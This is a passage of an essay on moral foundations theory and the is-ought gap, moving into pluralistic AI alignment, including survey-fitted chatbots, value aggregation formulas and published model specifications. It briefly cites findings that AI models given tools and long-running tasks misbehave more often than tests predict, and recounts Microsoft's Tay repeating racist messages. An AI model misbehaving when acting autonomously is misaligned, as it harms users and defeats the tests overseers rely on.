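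Greene's main evidence comes from the trolley problem. About 90% of people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In one of his experiments, only about 30% thought it acceptable to save the five by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, but about 60% accepted using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Greene infers that people are reacting largely to the use of direct physical force, often without realizing it. Yet he says that if someone phoned from the footbridge asking for advice, nobody would answer that it depends on whether the caller will use his hands or a switch.

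The percentages are evidence about what influences people. The phone call is a way to get listeners to accept the normative premise that using one's hands makes no moral difference. That premise is plausible, but the experiment didn't establish it.

Greene thinks his argument lets us "cross the is, ought divide". Whatever our standard of good and bad, he argues, it would be a "cognitive miracle" if untrained instincts met it on new problems. One exception is the standard that acts are right whenever they feel right, which instincts would meet without a miracle. The argument also assumes that we shouldn't trust a faculty where we have no reason to think it reliable. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it is a norm, so Greene hasn't derived an "ought" from facts alone.

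The camera analogy doesn't favor care over loyalty either. Greene uses a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which a passer-by could save a drowning child by ruining an expensive suit. Most people think it monstrous to let the child drown, yet they don't condemn someone who buys the suit instead of giving the money to save a child abroad. Greene suspects that our emotions under-react to distant suffering. If so, care is an automatic setting that fails in such cases. The analogy therefore supports deliberating about every foundation. Greene takes the aim of that deliberation from the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, and that choice needs a separate moral argument.

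The philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed Greene's later book *Moral Tribes* in *You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans*. He grants that experiments and brain data support some of Greene's hypotheses, but calls evolutionary theorizing about human psychology necessarily speculative. This doubt applies to the camera argument, which depends partly on what our instincts evolved to handle.

In *Types of Intuition*, published in the London Review of Books, Nagel also describes a case where it is hard to tell whether an intuition is misfiring. During the Second World War, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire questioned a prisoner who would talk only if Hampshire guaranteed that he would be handed over to the British. Hampshire said he couldn't guarantee it, the man told him nothing, and the French shot the prisoner. Nagel leaves open whether Hampshire should have lied. A brain scan might have shown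 which brain processes produced Hampshire's reluctance to lie, but not whether that reluctance was squeamishness or respect for the prisoner.

### Two reviews of *The Righteous Mind*

Nagel reviewed Haidt's book for The New York Review of Books in December 2012. In his opening paragraphs, which Afflictor's *Human Beings Want To Understand Themselves* reproduces, he raises a problem for anyone who accepts a scientific account of morality. They can see moral beliefs from outside, as products of evolution and upbringing, but they still have to make moral judgments and political choices.

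Haidt is in that position, since he has moral views of his own and denies that he is a relativist. Nagel asks what grounds Haidt could have for thinking those views true. The evolutionary explanation can't provide those grounds, because it explains his opponents' convictions just as well. Haidt needs some other reason, and he tries to give one by appealing to the total good.

Nagel also objects to Haidt's appeal to the total good. He doubts that loyalty, authority and sanctity could serve that good, or even exist, if they were only means to it. This objection goes beyond the is-ought gap, because Nagel is disputing the normative premise that Haidt supplies. But it is also partly a prediction about psychology, and it may be wrong, since lawmakers could value patriotism for its effects while citizens went on valuing it for itself.

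John Jost's review for *Science*, which The Monkey Cage's *Jost Haidt* quotes at length, is closer to Hume's complaint. Haidt had accused psychologists of explaining conservatism away by tracing it to strict parents, fear of change or existential dread. He proposed to start by assuming that conservatives are as sincere as liberals. Jost replied that people can sincerely hold beliefs rooted in childhood, and that explaining a belief is different from explaining it away. He wrote that questions about the psychological underpinnings of a belief system "are distinct from questions about its validity".

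Jost is right that sincerity doesn't make conservatives' moral views correct, but by the same reasoning, he can't show that those views are wrong by tracing them to a fear of change. He also complains that Haidt dismisses the possibility that liberal impartiality is "a tremendous cultural achievement". Psychologists can document that people now care about violence toward more kinds of victim than their grandparents did, but to call this an achievement, Jost has to judge that the wider concern is better.

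### Which of Haidt's claims the objection reaches

Haidt has a good answer to the charge that his early work confuses facts with values. His 2001 paper, published three years before moral foundations theory appeared, sets out the intuitionist account of moral judgment that the theory adopted. It opens with Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Most people condemn them immediately and then struggle to say why. Haidt stresses that his model is "not a normative or prescriptive claim", so it leaves open whether Julie and Mark did anything wrong. He also cites research in which following moral intuitions led to bad and even disastrous results in public policy.

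In *The Righteous Mind*, he similarly calls gut feelings "often disastrous as a basis for public policy, science, and law", in a passage quoted by the online essay *Book Review*. His remedy differs from Greene's, because he distrusts individual reasoners and puts his hope in groups whose members can challenge one another.

Those disclaimers don't cover everything Haidt has written. According to Juzaszek, he has admitted in correspondence that *The Righteous Mind* turns normative towards the end. The objection affects some of his claims and not others:

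- People moralize more than harm and fairness. This is a factual claim, so critics have to answer it with evidence about what people moralize.
- Liberals who want to persuade conservatives should learn how they think. This is advice for people who already have the goal, and the gap is no obstacle to it.
- Liberals should take conservative concerns seriously. If this means listening without assuming bad faith, evidence of sincerity and a modest norm of fair dealing are enough. If it means giving loyalty, authority and sanctity weight in deciding what is right, sincerity is not enough, and the objection applies.
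- Laws should protect binding norms when doing so serves the total good. Haidt states his normative premise here, so critics have to attack that premise or his facts.
- Nobody should prescribe one configuration of foundations for all societies. Haidt supports this by describing the mind as a toolbox that people can use to build effective moral communities. That works as an argument about effectiveness, provided that effective communities are worth having. The mere presence of a tool in the box proves nothing about its value, since people also come equipped for revenge.

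### Explaining the binding foundations by authoritarianism

The same test applies to research that critics use against the binding foundations. Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi (2014) measured people's foundation scores along with their authoritarianism (roughly, a readiness to submit to established authorities and punish those who defy convention) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). Higher authoritarianism statistically accounted for conservatives' greater concern with loyalty, authority and purity, and lower social dominance orientation accounted for liberals' greater concern with care and fairness. Binding concerns also correlated with more hostility between groups and support for discrimination, while concerns with care and fairness correlated with less of both. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* reports a compatible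 result from 157 people: those with stronger individualizing concerns had less negative attitudes to immigrants, and social dominance orientation statistically accounted for the link.

These are correlations, so they don't establish that authoritarianism produces the binding concerns. Some of the link may also come from overlap between the questionnaires, since the usual authoritarianism scales ask about respect for authority and tradition too. But suppose that the causal story is right. Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi suggest that their findings might lead some people to question whether researchers should treat preferences based on authoritarianism and social dominance as moral, rather than as amoral or immoral. Someone who dismisses the binding foundations on this ground is arguing as follows:

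1. Conservatives value loyalty, authority and sanctity more than liberals do because they are more authoritarian.
2. So loyalty, authority and sanctity deserve no moral weight.

This argument is invalid for the same reason as the one about five foundations. Line 1 is compatible with the norm *n*₅, which gives weight to all five. The critic needs to add a premise such as "concerns that come from authoritarianism deserve no moral weight". The critic must mean that authoritarianism is a bad source, which is a moral judgment. Merely having a psychological source can't be the problem, because the same study offers one for liberals' stronger concern with care and fairness. Line 1 is also only about a difference between groups. Even a complete explanation of why conservatives value loyalty more than liberals do would not explain why liberals value it at all.

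Critics have a stronger argument in the link between loyalty and hostility, since most people would agree that it is wrong to be hostile to others merely for belonging to another group. But this counts against loyalty only as far as loyalty leads to such hostility. Similarly, parental love leads some people to give jobs to their own children, but few of us conclude that parental love is worthless.

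*Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (2020) criticizes moral foundations researchers for providing no evidence on the "actual moral standing" of conservative preferences for loyalty, deference and purity. The criticism is accurate, but no psychologist has provided such evidence for care and fairness either. Psychological findings can't establish the moral standing of any concern without a premise about what gives a concern its standing.

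A more careful case against sanctity questions whether disgust is reliable. The bioethicist Leon Kass had argued that repugnance can express a wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate. Doris, Machery and Stich answer with the philosopher Daniel Kelly's theory that human disgust combines a mechanism for detecting poisonous food with another for avoiding parasites. On Kelly's account, moral judgment now uses this reaction too, but cues of poisoning and contamination still trigger it, so people confuse what their culture finds icky with what is wrong. The bridge premise is that a feeling is poor evidence of wrongness if morally irrelevant cues set it off. That is easier to accept than dismissing anything authoritarians care about, but the critic still has to judge which cues are morally irrelevant. Even if the argument succeeds, it only discredits disgust as evidence, so someone who values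 sanctity for other reasons, such as a religious duty, could accept it.

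## Proposals to fit AI models to human moral profiles, and the case against them

A company that releases a chatbot has to give it some values. Even a chatbot that declines to comment on moral questions follows somebody's decision about which questions count as moral. Many AI researchers would like to base such decisions on what people value. Their proposals belong to pluralistic alignment, which aims to design AI systems that serve people with differing values. Moral foundations theory attracts these researchers because it comes with ready-made questionnaires. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) describes the theory as widely adopted for assessing models.

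### Why use measured values?

The case for fitting AI models to human moral profiles begins with developers' lack of authority to choose the values themselves. Nobody elected an AI company's employees to decide how much family loyalty should count in advice to millions of people. Even if their values are excellent, users who disagree have no particular reason to defer to them and cannot vote them out. The is-ought gap doesn't help the developers, because their beliefs can't establish what is right any more than a survey can. If neither set of values comes with a proof, the public's values at least belong to the people who will live with the system.

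People also disagree, and the standard way of training chatbots handles this badly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers the second model scores highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that this method assumes a model should fit the "average" preference and treats differences between people as noise. They think the differences are worth keeping, partly because many societies see accepting competing values as good in itself.

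Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many models skew male, white, American, liberal and wealthy in outlook. Foundation scores make this kind of complaint specific enough for others to check. A model might, for example, score 1.2 points below the people of some country on authority but match them on care. Developers' values influence their models whether or not anyone measures the result, but measuring it lets outsiders see how far a model differs from other people. The scores don't show whether that difference is a fault. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares models' scores with people's, ends with the question of whether matching a human baseline should be the goal at all.

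### Three ways to be pluralistic

Someone who accepts this case still has to decide how a model should handle the disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. Suppose the woman from earlier, whose brother has stolen money, asks a chatbot whether to report him.

- Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. She would read the case for reporting him and the case for protecting him.
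- Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective. If she explains that family comes first for her, it advises her on that basis.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 70% of Norwegians would report the brother, so do 70% of the model's answers.

The last of these has a simple formal statement. For a question *x*, a possible answer *y* and a group of people *G*,

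P(model answers *y* to *x*) ≈ P(member of *G* answers *y* to *x*)

Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, because a chatbot that confidently takes one side can sway its users. Steering a model toward particular values suits personalization, and matching a population's distribution of views suits researchers who want to simulate that population or try out a survey.

All three require a value judgment that the data can't supply. For an Overton model, someone must define "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and they let developers add restrictions, such as for safety. Someone must also decide which perspectives a steerable model may adopt. A distributional model needs a population to match, and Sorensen and colleagues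 leave open which population that should be for ChatGPT. The model will also repeat a harmful opinion as often as people in that population hold it.

Sorensen and colleagues also suspected that ordinary alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, and tested this on several models from 2024 and earlier. They compared the models' answers to international opinion questions with those of people in particular countries, using a measure of difference on which 0 means identical distributions. For the United States, alignment training raised the score of Google's Gemma from 0.36 to 0.52 and that of the larger of two Llama 2 models from 0.37 to 0.53. GPT-3's score barely changed (0.40 to 0.42), and on a separate personality test its answers moved closer to people's. They urge caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that the two versions they compared were the same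 model before and after training. The overall pattern is fairly clear, but less pluralism isn't necessarily bad. A model that repeats a population's cruel opinions less often than the population does is less pluralistic in this sense but probably better.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a claim to be pluralistic means little until somebody says whose values define success. The same survey can give different targets for a whole population, a country and a subgroup. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a measured group of people. Four of those 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four looked at a particular country or subgroup.

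*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains small models for the Overton form by rewarding them for covering many distinct perspectives in a single answer. One model with three billion parameters averaged 46.7 on the paper's coverage test after training, compared with 27.2 for the original model when prompted for several perspectives. However, another model generated the perspectives used as targets, and people then reviewed them. A high score therefore shows that a model covers generated predictions of what people might say that passed human review.

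### Comparing chatbots with Reddit users

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used judgments that people had posted on Reddit, unprompted by researchers. They came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum with over 22 million members, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Models train on Reddit, so they might repeat verdicts they have already seen. To prevent this, Russo and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, retell posts from the second half of 2024 in neutral language, and kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, each with a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a written reason.

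Each model judged every dilemma as many times as people had, 32 on average. If 60% of commenters called an act acceptable and 90% of a model's answers did, the gap was 30 percentage points. Among single models, OpenAI's had the smallest average gap, about 25 points, and a panel that pooled several companies' models reached 22. The models came close to people when nearly all commenters agreed. When commenters split evenly, the gap grew to about 30 points even for the panel, because models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable".

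Russo and colleagues then looked at the reasons. They used an automatic classifier to pick out 3,783 different expressions of value, which clustering and five human annotators reduced to 60 values, such as autonomy, honesty and child welfare. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models were overusing values that are also popular with people, above all autonomy, which accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'.

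To narrow the gap, Russo and colleagues developed a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often commenters appeal to each of the 60 values across all dilemmas.
2. Estimate separate frequencies for each topic, such as family or money. The method draws these from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of proportions, which keeps them fairly close to the overall counts.
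3. For each answer the model is to give, draw a small value profile at random from the frequencies for that topic. A profile might be honesty 0.5, compassion 0.3 and responsibility 0.2.
4. Put the profile in the prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma by it.

The answers vary because the profiles do. The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The top ten values made up 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%.

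This is strong evidence that varied value profiles can make a model's answers vary much as people's do, but it isn't evidence for profiles based on moral foundations. Russo and colleagues also built profiles from the six foundations in two ways, and neither improved on the existing baselines. They suspect that the foundations are too broad to guide a judgment about a particular quarrel. That seems right, since you can know that someone cares about fairness without knowing whether she thinks a man should pay for his brother's degree.

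The human baseline consists of people who choose to judge strangers on Reddit, and loyalty, authority and purity are not among their ten most common values. A model that matched them perfectly might still be far from the views of elderly churchgoers in Poland, for example. The profiles came from the same collection of comments used to test the method, so the result doesn't show how well it would work for a community whose reasoning nobody had recorded. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced them.

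### Foundations as targets

Several research groups have built systems on the foundations directly. In the approach of Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, the target is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with up to six foundations including liberty. A language model scores each possible response to a question on every foundation, and a formula picks the response whose scores lie closest to the target. Suppose the target is 0.9 for care and 0.3 for authority. A response that scores 0.8 and 0.4 is at a distance of

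√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

and one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 is at a distance of

√(0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.72

so the system picks the first. Users can inspect the scores and see why.

Feeding a person's MFQ results into this system would be a mistake, though, because a score of 0 means something different in each. In the system's training examples, a response scores 0 if it rejects a moral rule connected with the foundation, 0.5 if the foundation doesn't come into it, and 1 if it supports such a rule. A respondent who scores 0 on authority in the MFQ has said that authority is irrelevant to her, but entering that 0 into the system would favor advice that defies authority. The distance formula is also odd, because a response can lose points for being too caring when the target for care is 0.9.

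*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) avoids the second problem by giving every person a set of weights. It uses the six foundations of the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward in line with merit). If a response *i* has six foundation scores φ₁(*i*), …, φ₆(*i*), its reward for person *n* is

R*ₙ*(*i*) = *w*₁φ₁(*i*) + … + *w*₆φ₆(*i*)

where the weights are that person's own. More care is always better for someone with a positive weight on care, and two people can rank the same responses differently. The formula does assume that enough of one foundation can make up for any shortage of another. Many people would deny that about sanctity.

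Other systems combine the foundations without representing anyone's profile. In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) trained five copies of a model, each on examples for one foundation. They then split the models' answers into single moral claims and assembled a final answer from the best pair of claims. The combined system scored 0.910 for textual similarity to a reference answer, compared with 0.866 for the best single-foundation model. But each question had only one reference answer, so the test measures agreement with that answer, not how well the system represents disagreement. The system's weights also depend on how much the five sets of scores differ, not on how much any person cares about each foundation. An earlier system, *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), is closer to using a human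 profile because it combines the answers of several such models according to a profile of the user.

*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares models with people on a Norwegian version of the questionnaire before trying to steer the models. Some of the other work covers only English-speaking countries.

### A profile that belongs to nobody

It makes a great difference how a developer uses such profiles. Imagine a town of 100 people, with invented and deliberately extreme scores. Sixty of them score 4 on fairness and 1 on loyalty, and the other forty score 1 on fairness and 4 on loyalty. The averages are

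fairness: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8

loyalty: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

Nobody in the town has a profile close to this one, but it has the smallest average squared distance from the 100 people's profiles, so a developer who minimizes that error will choose it.

Suppose everyone in town asks a chatbot whether to report a brother who has stolen money, and the people and the chatbot all follow whichever foundation scores higher. The sixty would report him, and the forty would keep quiet. A developer could fit the chatbot to the average profile, have it pick a townsperson's profile at random for each answer, or steer it to each user's own profile.

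| | Fit the average | Sample the distribution | Steer by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that say "report him" | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Answers that match the view of the sixty, when they ask | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Answers that match the view of the forty, when they ask | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Answers that match the user's own view, overall | 60% | 52% | 100% |

Fitting the average leaves out the minority's views. Sampling reproduces the town's opinions in their exact proportions, but because the chatbot draws its profile without regard to who is asking, it matches that person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for the average. It may also give the same person opposite advice on Monday and Tuesday, which is fine in a simulated survey but poor in an adviser. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows its variety only to someone who asks many times,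 while most users get one reply, so they suggest putting several perspectives into a single answer.

Steering looks best in the table only because the table assumes that the chatbot knows each user's profile. The chatbot could ask users to fill in a questionnaire, or guess from their age, religion or politics. Sorensen and colleagues warn that guessing invites stereotypes. Its errors also may not show up in the totals. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the groups gives answer A to 20% of the first and 80% of the second. Overall it chooses A half the time, as people do, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

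The rule that the higher score wins is another simplification. The MFQ doesn't measure trade-offs, so someone who scores 4 on fairness and 1 on loyalty might still protect her brother. Real groups also differ less than these two, especially on care and fairness, so averaging should do less damage on those foundations than on authority or sanctity.

More accurate profiles would fix much of this, but they wouldn't help when a man who scores very high on authority asks how to make his wife obey him. A chatbot fitted perfectly to his profile would advise him according to his values. One fitted to the public's values might be no better if he lived somewhere where most people agreed with him.

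### Mimetic and anchored alignment

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) base their objection in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* on cases of this kind. They call alignment mimetic if a system imitates human activity that reflects values, including survey answers as well as behavior. Alignment is anchored if it ties a system to values that matter in their own right, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, with familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who is looking for your spouse.

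Their main example of mimicry going wrong is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, began to repeat their racist and misogynistic messages, and was soon taken offline. A subtler case is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians, and behaved well only because they did. They suggest that on a crowded New York street, the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled its way through.

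Kim and colleagues accept that the argument for mimicry is valid once it includes the premise "machines ought to have our values", but they reject that premise. They say that people cheat a little, and that a machine that copied them would do harm. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want all the values they observe in others, even for themselves.

The first of these points is weaker against the MFQ than against Tay, because questionnaires ask people what they endorse, and someone who pads his expenses can sincerely rate honesty highly. But endorsed values can be terrible too. Kim and colleagues mention the Pennsylvania constitutional convention of 1837–38, whose delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A faithful profile of those delegates would have included that conviction. The charge of self-defeat depends on what "our values" means. If it means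 the values people would hold after careful reflection, people may well want machines to have them, but no survey has measured those values.

Researchers do take the step that Kim and colleagues object to. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 49 relied on moral foundations theory. One of the 92 called the theory an ethical framework. Several others described their work as descriptive or applied ethics but then used their models to judge new situations as right or wrong, without normative justification. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 alignment papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that researchers often left the normative basis unspecified and the target population vague, and rarely justified their design choices.

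Kim and colleagues propose instead to base machine ethics on three principles: generalization, respect for autonomy, and maximizing welfare. Generalization requires that an agent's reasons would still make sense if everyone acted on them. Suppose I steal a watch from a shop display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and I couldn't get away with it. The theft is wrong because my reasons would no longer hold if everyone acted on them, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require a survey or even an intuition.

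Applying a principle sometimes requires facts about what people think. In some places, drivers on a main road expect others to push in from side streets, and they make room, while in other places drivers consider pushing in wrong. A self-driving car would need to know the local custom to judge whether pushing in passes the generalization test and whether other drivers have in effect consented to it. In what Kim and colleagues call a hybrid approach, the machine treats the local opinion as a relevant fact rather than adopting it as its own principle.

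Moral foundations scores could serve a similar purpose. If the woman's family regards informing on a relative as unforgivable, an adviser that considers only welfare still needs this information, because she may lose her family if she reports her brother.

The problem with anchoring is that somebody has to choose the principles. Philosophers dispute all three, and a company that picked them would face the same complaint about authority that made measurement attractive. *MoralReason* (2025) trained a model to reason like a utilitarian and, separately, like a deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rules. Both attempts worked, so developers can anchor a model to either theory, but the results don't settle which one they should prefer.

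### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, attacks both approaches. The target is any attempt to write down or learn human values once and then optimize a system towards the result, whether that result is a set of survey scores or a list of principles. Spizzirri combines three problems:

- The is-ought gap. If a person prefers one answer to another, the choice may express a deep conviction, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and more such data won't show which choices deserve to count.
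- Value pluralism. Spizzirri follows Isaiah Berlin, whom Haidt also cites, in holding that some values have no common measure. A system can keep several goals separate for a while, but when it acts it has to pick one option, and then it must weigh the goals after all, choose arbitrarily or ask a human.
- The extended frame problem. AI systems change the world in which people formed their values. Developers might train a system to obtain users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Years later, users may approve almost anything because the system has won their trust, and explicit approval no longer guarantees what made consent matter.

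According to Spizzirri, the usual remedies undermine one another. Richer data about people's choices might narrow the first gap, but if values conflict without a common measure, the data will contain the same conflicts. Keeping several separate goals accommodates pluralism, but the goals change meaning as the system changes the world.

The third problem applies quite directly to moral foundations scores. Suppose a survey found strong support for loyalty to friends in 2011. A developer couldn't learn from it whether people now think it disloyal to paste a friend's private messages into a chatbot and ask what she meant. A new survey could include that question, and Spizzirri accepts that updating is a move in the right direction, but calls each update only "a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri wants systems whose values, and the concepts behind them, develop continuously through contact with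 people.

The argument from pluralism proves less than Spizzirri suggests. People also have to act when their values conflict, and we don't usually conclude that all their choices are arbitrary. Spizzirri's own alternative, a system that keeps learning, faces the same problem whenever it has to act. Spizzirri calls the paper's answer to this a way of living with pluralism, "which is all that humans manage". If that is good enough for a system that keeps learning, it is hard to see why it could never be good enough for a fixed one.

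The claim about closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the world it governs, is more persuasive but needs better evidence. Spizzirri cites findings that models with tools and long-running tasks misbehave more often than ordinary tests predict. These findings fit the theory, but simpler explanations could also account for them, such as tests that leave out the relevant situations. Open development is also risky, because a system that revises its moral concepts as it goes might revise them badly or be manipulated. Spizzirri acknowledges these risks, argues that developers could observe and manage them, and limits the case against fixed values to increasingly autonomous systems. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor.

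### Limits, weights and written rules

Defenders of pluralistic alignment can reply to Kim and colleagues that few pluralists propose pure mimicry. Sorensen and colleagues want customization within bounds, and they suggest correcting a distributional model by excluding unreasonable answers. In this hybrid approach, principles set the limits and measured values guide the model within them. The limits would constrain how a model answers the man who wants an obedient wife, but probably not how it answers the woman with the thieving brother, since decent people disagree about her case.

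The limits then need a defense of their own. If "reasonable" means only that many people agree, the convention in Pennsylvania passes the test. Measured values don't take care of everything inside the limits either, because someone must still decide how to combine them. Sorensen and colleagues consider training a model to satisfy a "jury" of people whose individual ratings it predicts. With *n* jurors who give an answer the ratings *j*₁ to *jₙ*, one family of formulas for the overall score is

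*w*(α) = ((*j*₁^(1−α) + … + *jₙ*^(1−α)) / *n*)^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much inequality between jurors matters. At α = 0, the score is the plain average. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows without limit, the score comes to depend only on the least satisfied juror.

Suppose that sixty jurors rate one answer at 9 and forty rate it at 1, while all hundred rate a blander answer at 5.

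| | Divisive answer | Bland answer |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 5.8 | 5 |
| α = 1 | 3.7 | 5 |
| α very large | 1 | 5 |

The divisive answer wins only on the plain average. The ratings are the same throughout, and the developer could not learn which α is fair by collecting more ratings from the jurors. Sorensen and colleagues concede that anyone who thinks values have no common measure will object to the whole table.

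*Accounting for Context* (2026) combines principle and measurement differently. It weights ethical theories, such as consequentialism and deontology, according to an individual user's confidence in each, which can shift with the situation. This gives users a say without treating every preference as a moral principle. But when the weights depend on context, the standard way of combining theories can fail to favor an option that every theory prefers.

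Developers also write down their models' values. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to principles in plain language. Spizzirri objects that telling a model to be helpful and harmless names a conflict without resolving it, and that training then resolves it inside the model, where even the designers can't see how the two are weighted. This is a good objection to a constitution that says only to be helpful and harmless, but a weaker one to a long document that explains how to handle particular conflicts.

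Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should generally describe the significant views on a moral question without taking a side, but say clearly that grave violations of human rights are wrong. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 likewise favors balanced information and neutral wording on contested topics, without false balance where the evidence is clear. Both are close to Overton pluralism with limits. The companies set those limits themselves, so the problem of authority remains, but a published rule gives outsiders something definite to dispute. Surveys could help them by showing, for example, that half of a country disagrees on a question a company treats as settled. The company may still be right, but it should explain its reasons to those people.

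## Extra premises that could lead from the research to pluralism

A developer who wants to use surveys to help set a chatbot's limits needs a reason to think the surveys bear on what is right or fair. The premise "whatever people widely moralize matters" would provide one, but it is too strong because it would have justified caste. Weaker premises might work better. In *Charting Moral Psychology's Significance for Bioethics*, Klenk (2020) grants for the sake of argument that moral psychology is of little use to moral philosophers, who want to know whether such premises are true.

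Bioethicists, by contrast, have to help hospitals decide what to do, so they usually start from principles they already accept and ask what the facts imply. AI developers are in a position more like a hospital's than a philosopher's, but they still have to say which principle they are using.

Moral foundations research could lead to something called pluralism if combined with any of three principles: that shared intuitions are evidence, that moral rules must be ones humans can live by, or that institutions owe people who disagree terms they can accept. Only the first leads to the conclusion that loyalty or sanctity really matters.

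### Shared intuitions as evidence

If intuitions are evidence, the argument goes like this:

1. In many societies, people have the intuition that disloyalty, disrespect and degradation are wrong in themselves, as cruelty and cheating are.
2. A widely shared moral intuition gives some reason to believe its content, unless we have grounds for thinking it unreliable.
3. We have no such grounds here.
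4. So there is some reason to believe that loyalty, authority and sanctity matter in themselves, alongside care and fairness.

Line 2 is the bridge premise. It gives only "some reason", which other evidence can outweigh, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to defending caste. The conclusion is normative pluralism, or pluralism about moral truth.

Philosophers rely on something like this premise whenever they reject a theory because its implications seem monstrous. Reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, turns it into a procedure. You start with the moral judgments you are most confident of and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment clash, you revise whichever you trust less, until everything fits. A woman might believe that only suffering matters, but also be sure that it would be wrong to spit on a stranger's grave that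 nobody visits. She can give up that judgment or accept that respect for the dead matters too. If she keeps meeting clashes like this and keeps trusting her judgments more than her principle, she will end up a pluralist.

Caven (2015) writes in *Moral Disagreement* that W. D. Ross, Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams all used moral conflict to argue for normative pluralism. In Plato's example, a man borrows a weapon from a friend, who then goes mad and asks for it back. The man is right to keep the weapon, but he may still feel that he has wronged his friend by breaking a promise. If only one thing mattered and he had done what was best by that measure, it is hard to see what reason he would have for regret. Caven treats such regret as evidence that people are committed to several distinct values, but says that this doesn't necessarily prove that there are several. To infer that there are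 several values from people's commitment to them, a pluralist needs a premise like line 2.

Line 1 is less secure than it looks. One of its main supports is an experiment that Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) reported in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* They told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about acts designed to be offensive but harmless. In one story, a woman cleans her bathroom with an old national flag. In another, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week but doesn't. Students at elite universities saw these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, took a moralizing stance, and their emotional reactions predicted their moral judgments better than their views about harm did.

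*Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019) objects that the experiment didn't show that the people who condemned these acts thought them harmless. The researchers looked for harm to other individuals, but a participant might have believed that the woman with the flag harmed her country, or that some other act harmed God. An average of 73% of participants also said that seeing the acts in the disgusting stories would bother them, and some of them may have counted this as a harm. If so, the experiment shows less variety in people's moral concerns than Haidt and colleagues thought.

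How much this weakens the case for pluralism depends on what kind of harm people had in mind. If they thought that disrespect for the flag causes suffering by leading to disorder, their concern was care. If they thought that the woman injured the nation's honor without making any citizen worse off, a monist can call that "harm" only by stretching the word to cover most of what pluralists wanted to add. Researchers could find out by asking participants what the act harms, and whether they would still condemn it if convinced that nobody was worse off.

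Even a genuine intuition may be weak evidence. Let *M* be the claim that it is wrong to desecrate a flag even if nobody suffers, and let *I* be the discovery that many people have this intuition. Bayes's theorem gives

odds of *M* after learning *I* = odds of *M* before × P(*I* if *M* is true) / P(*I* if *M* is false)

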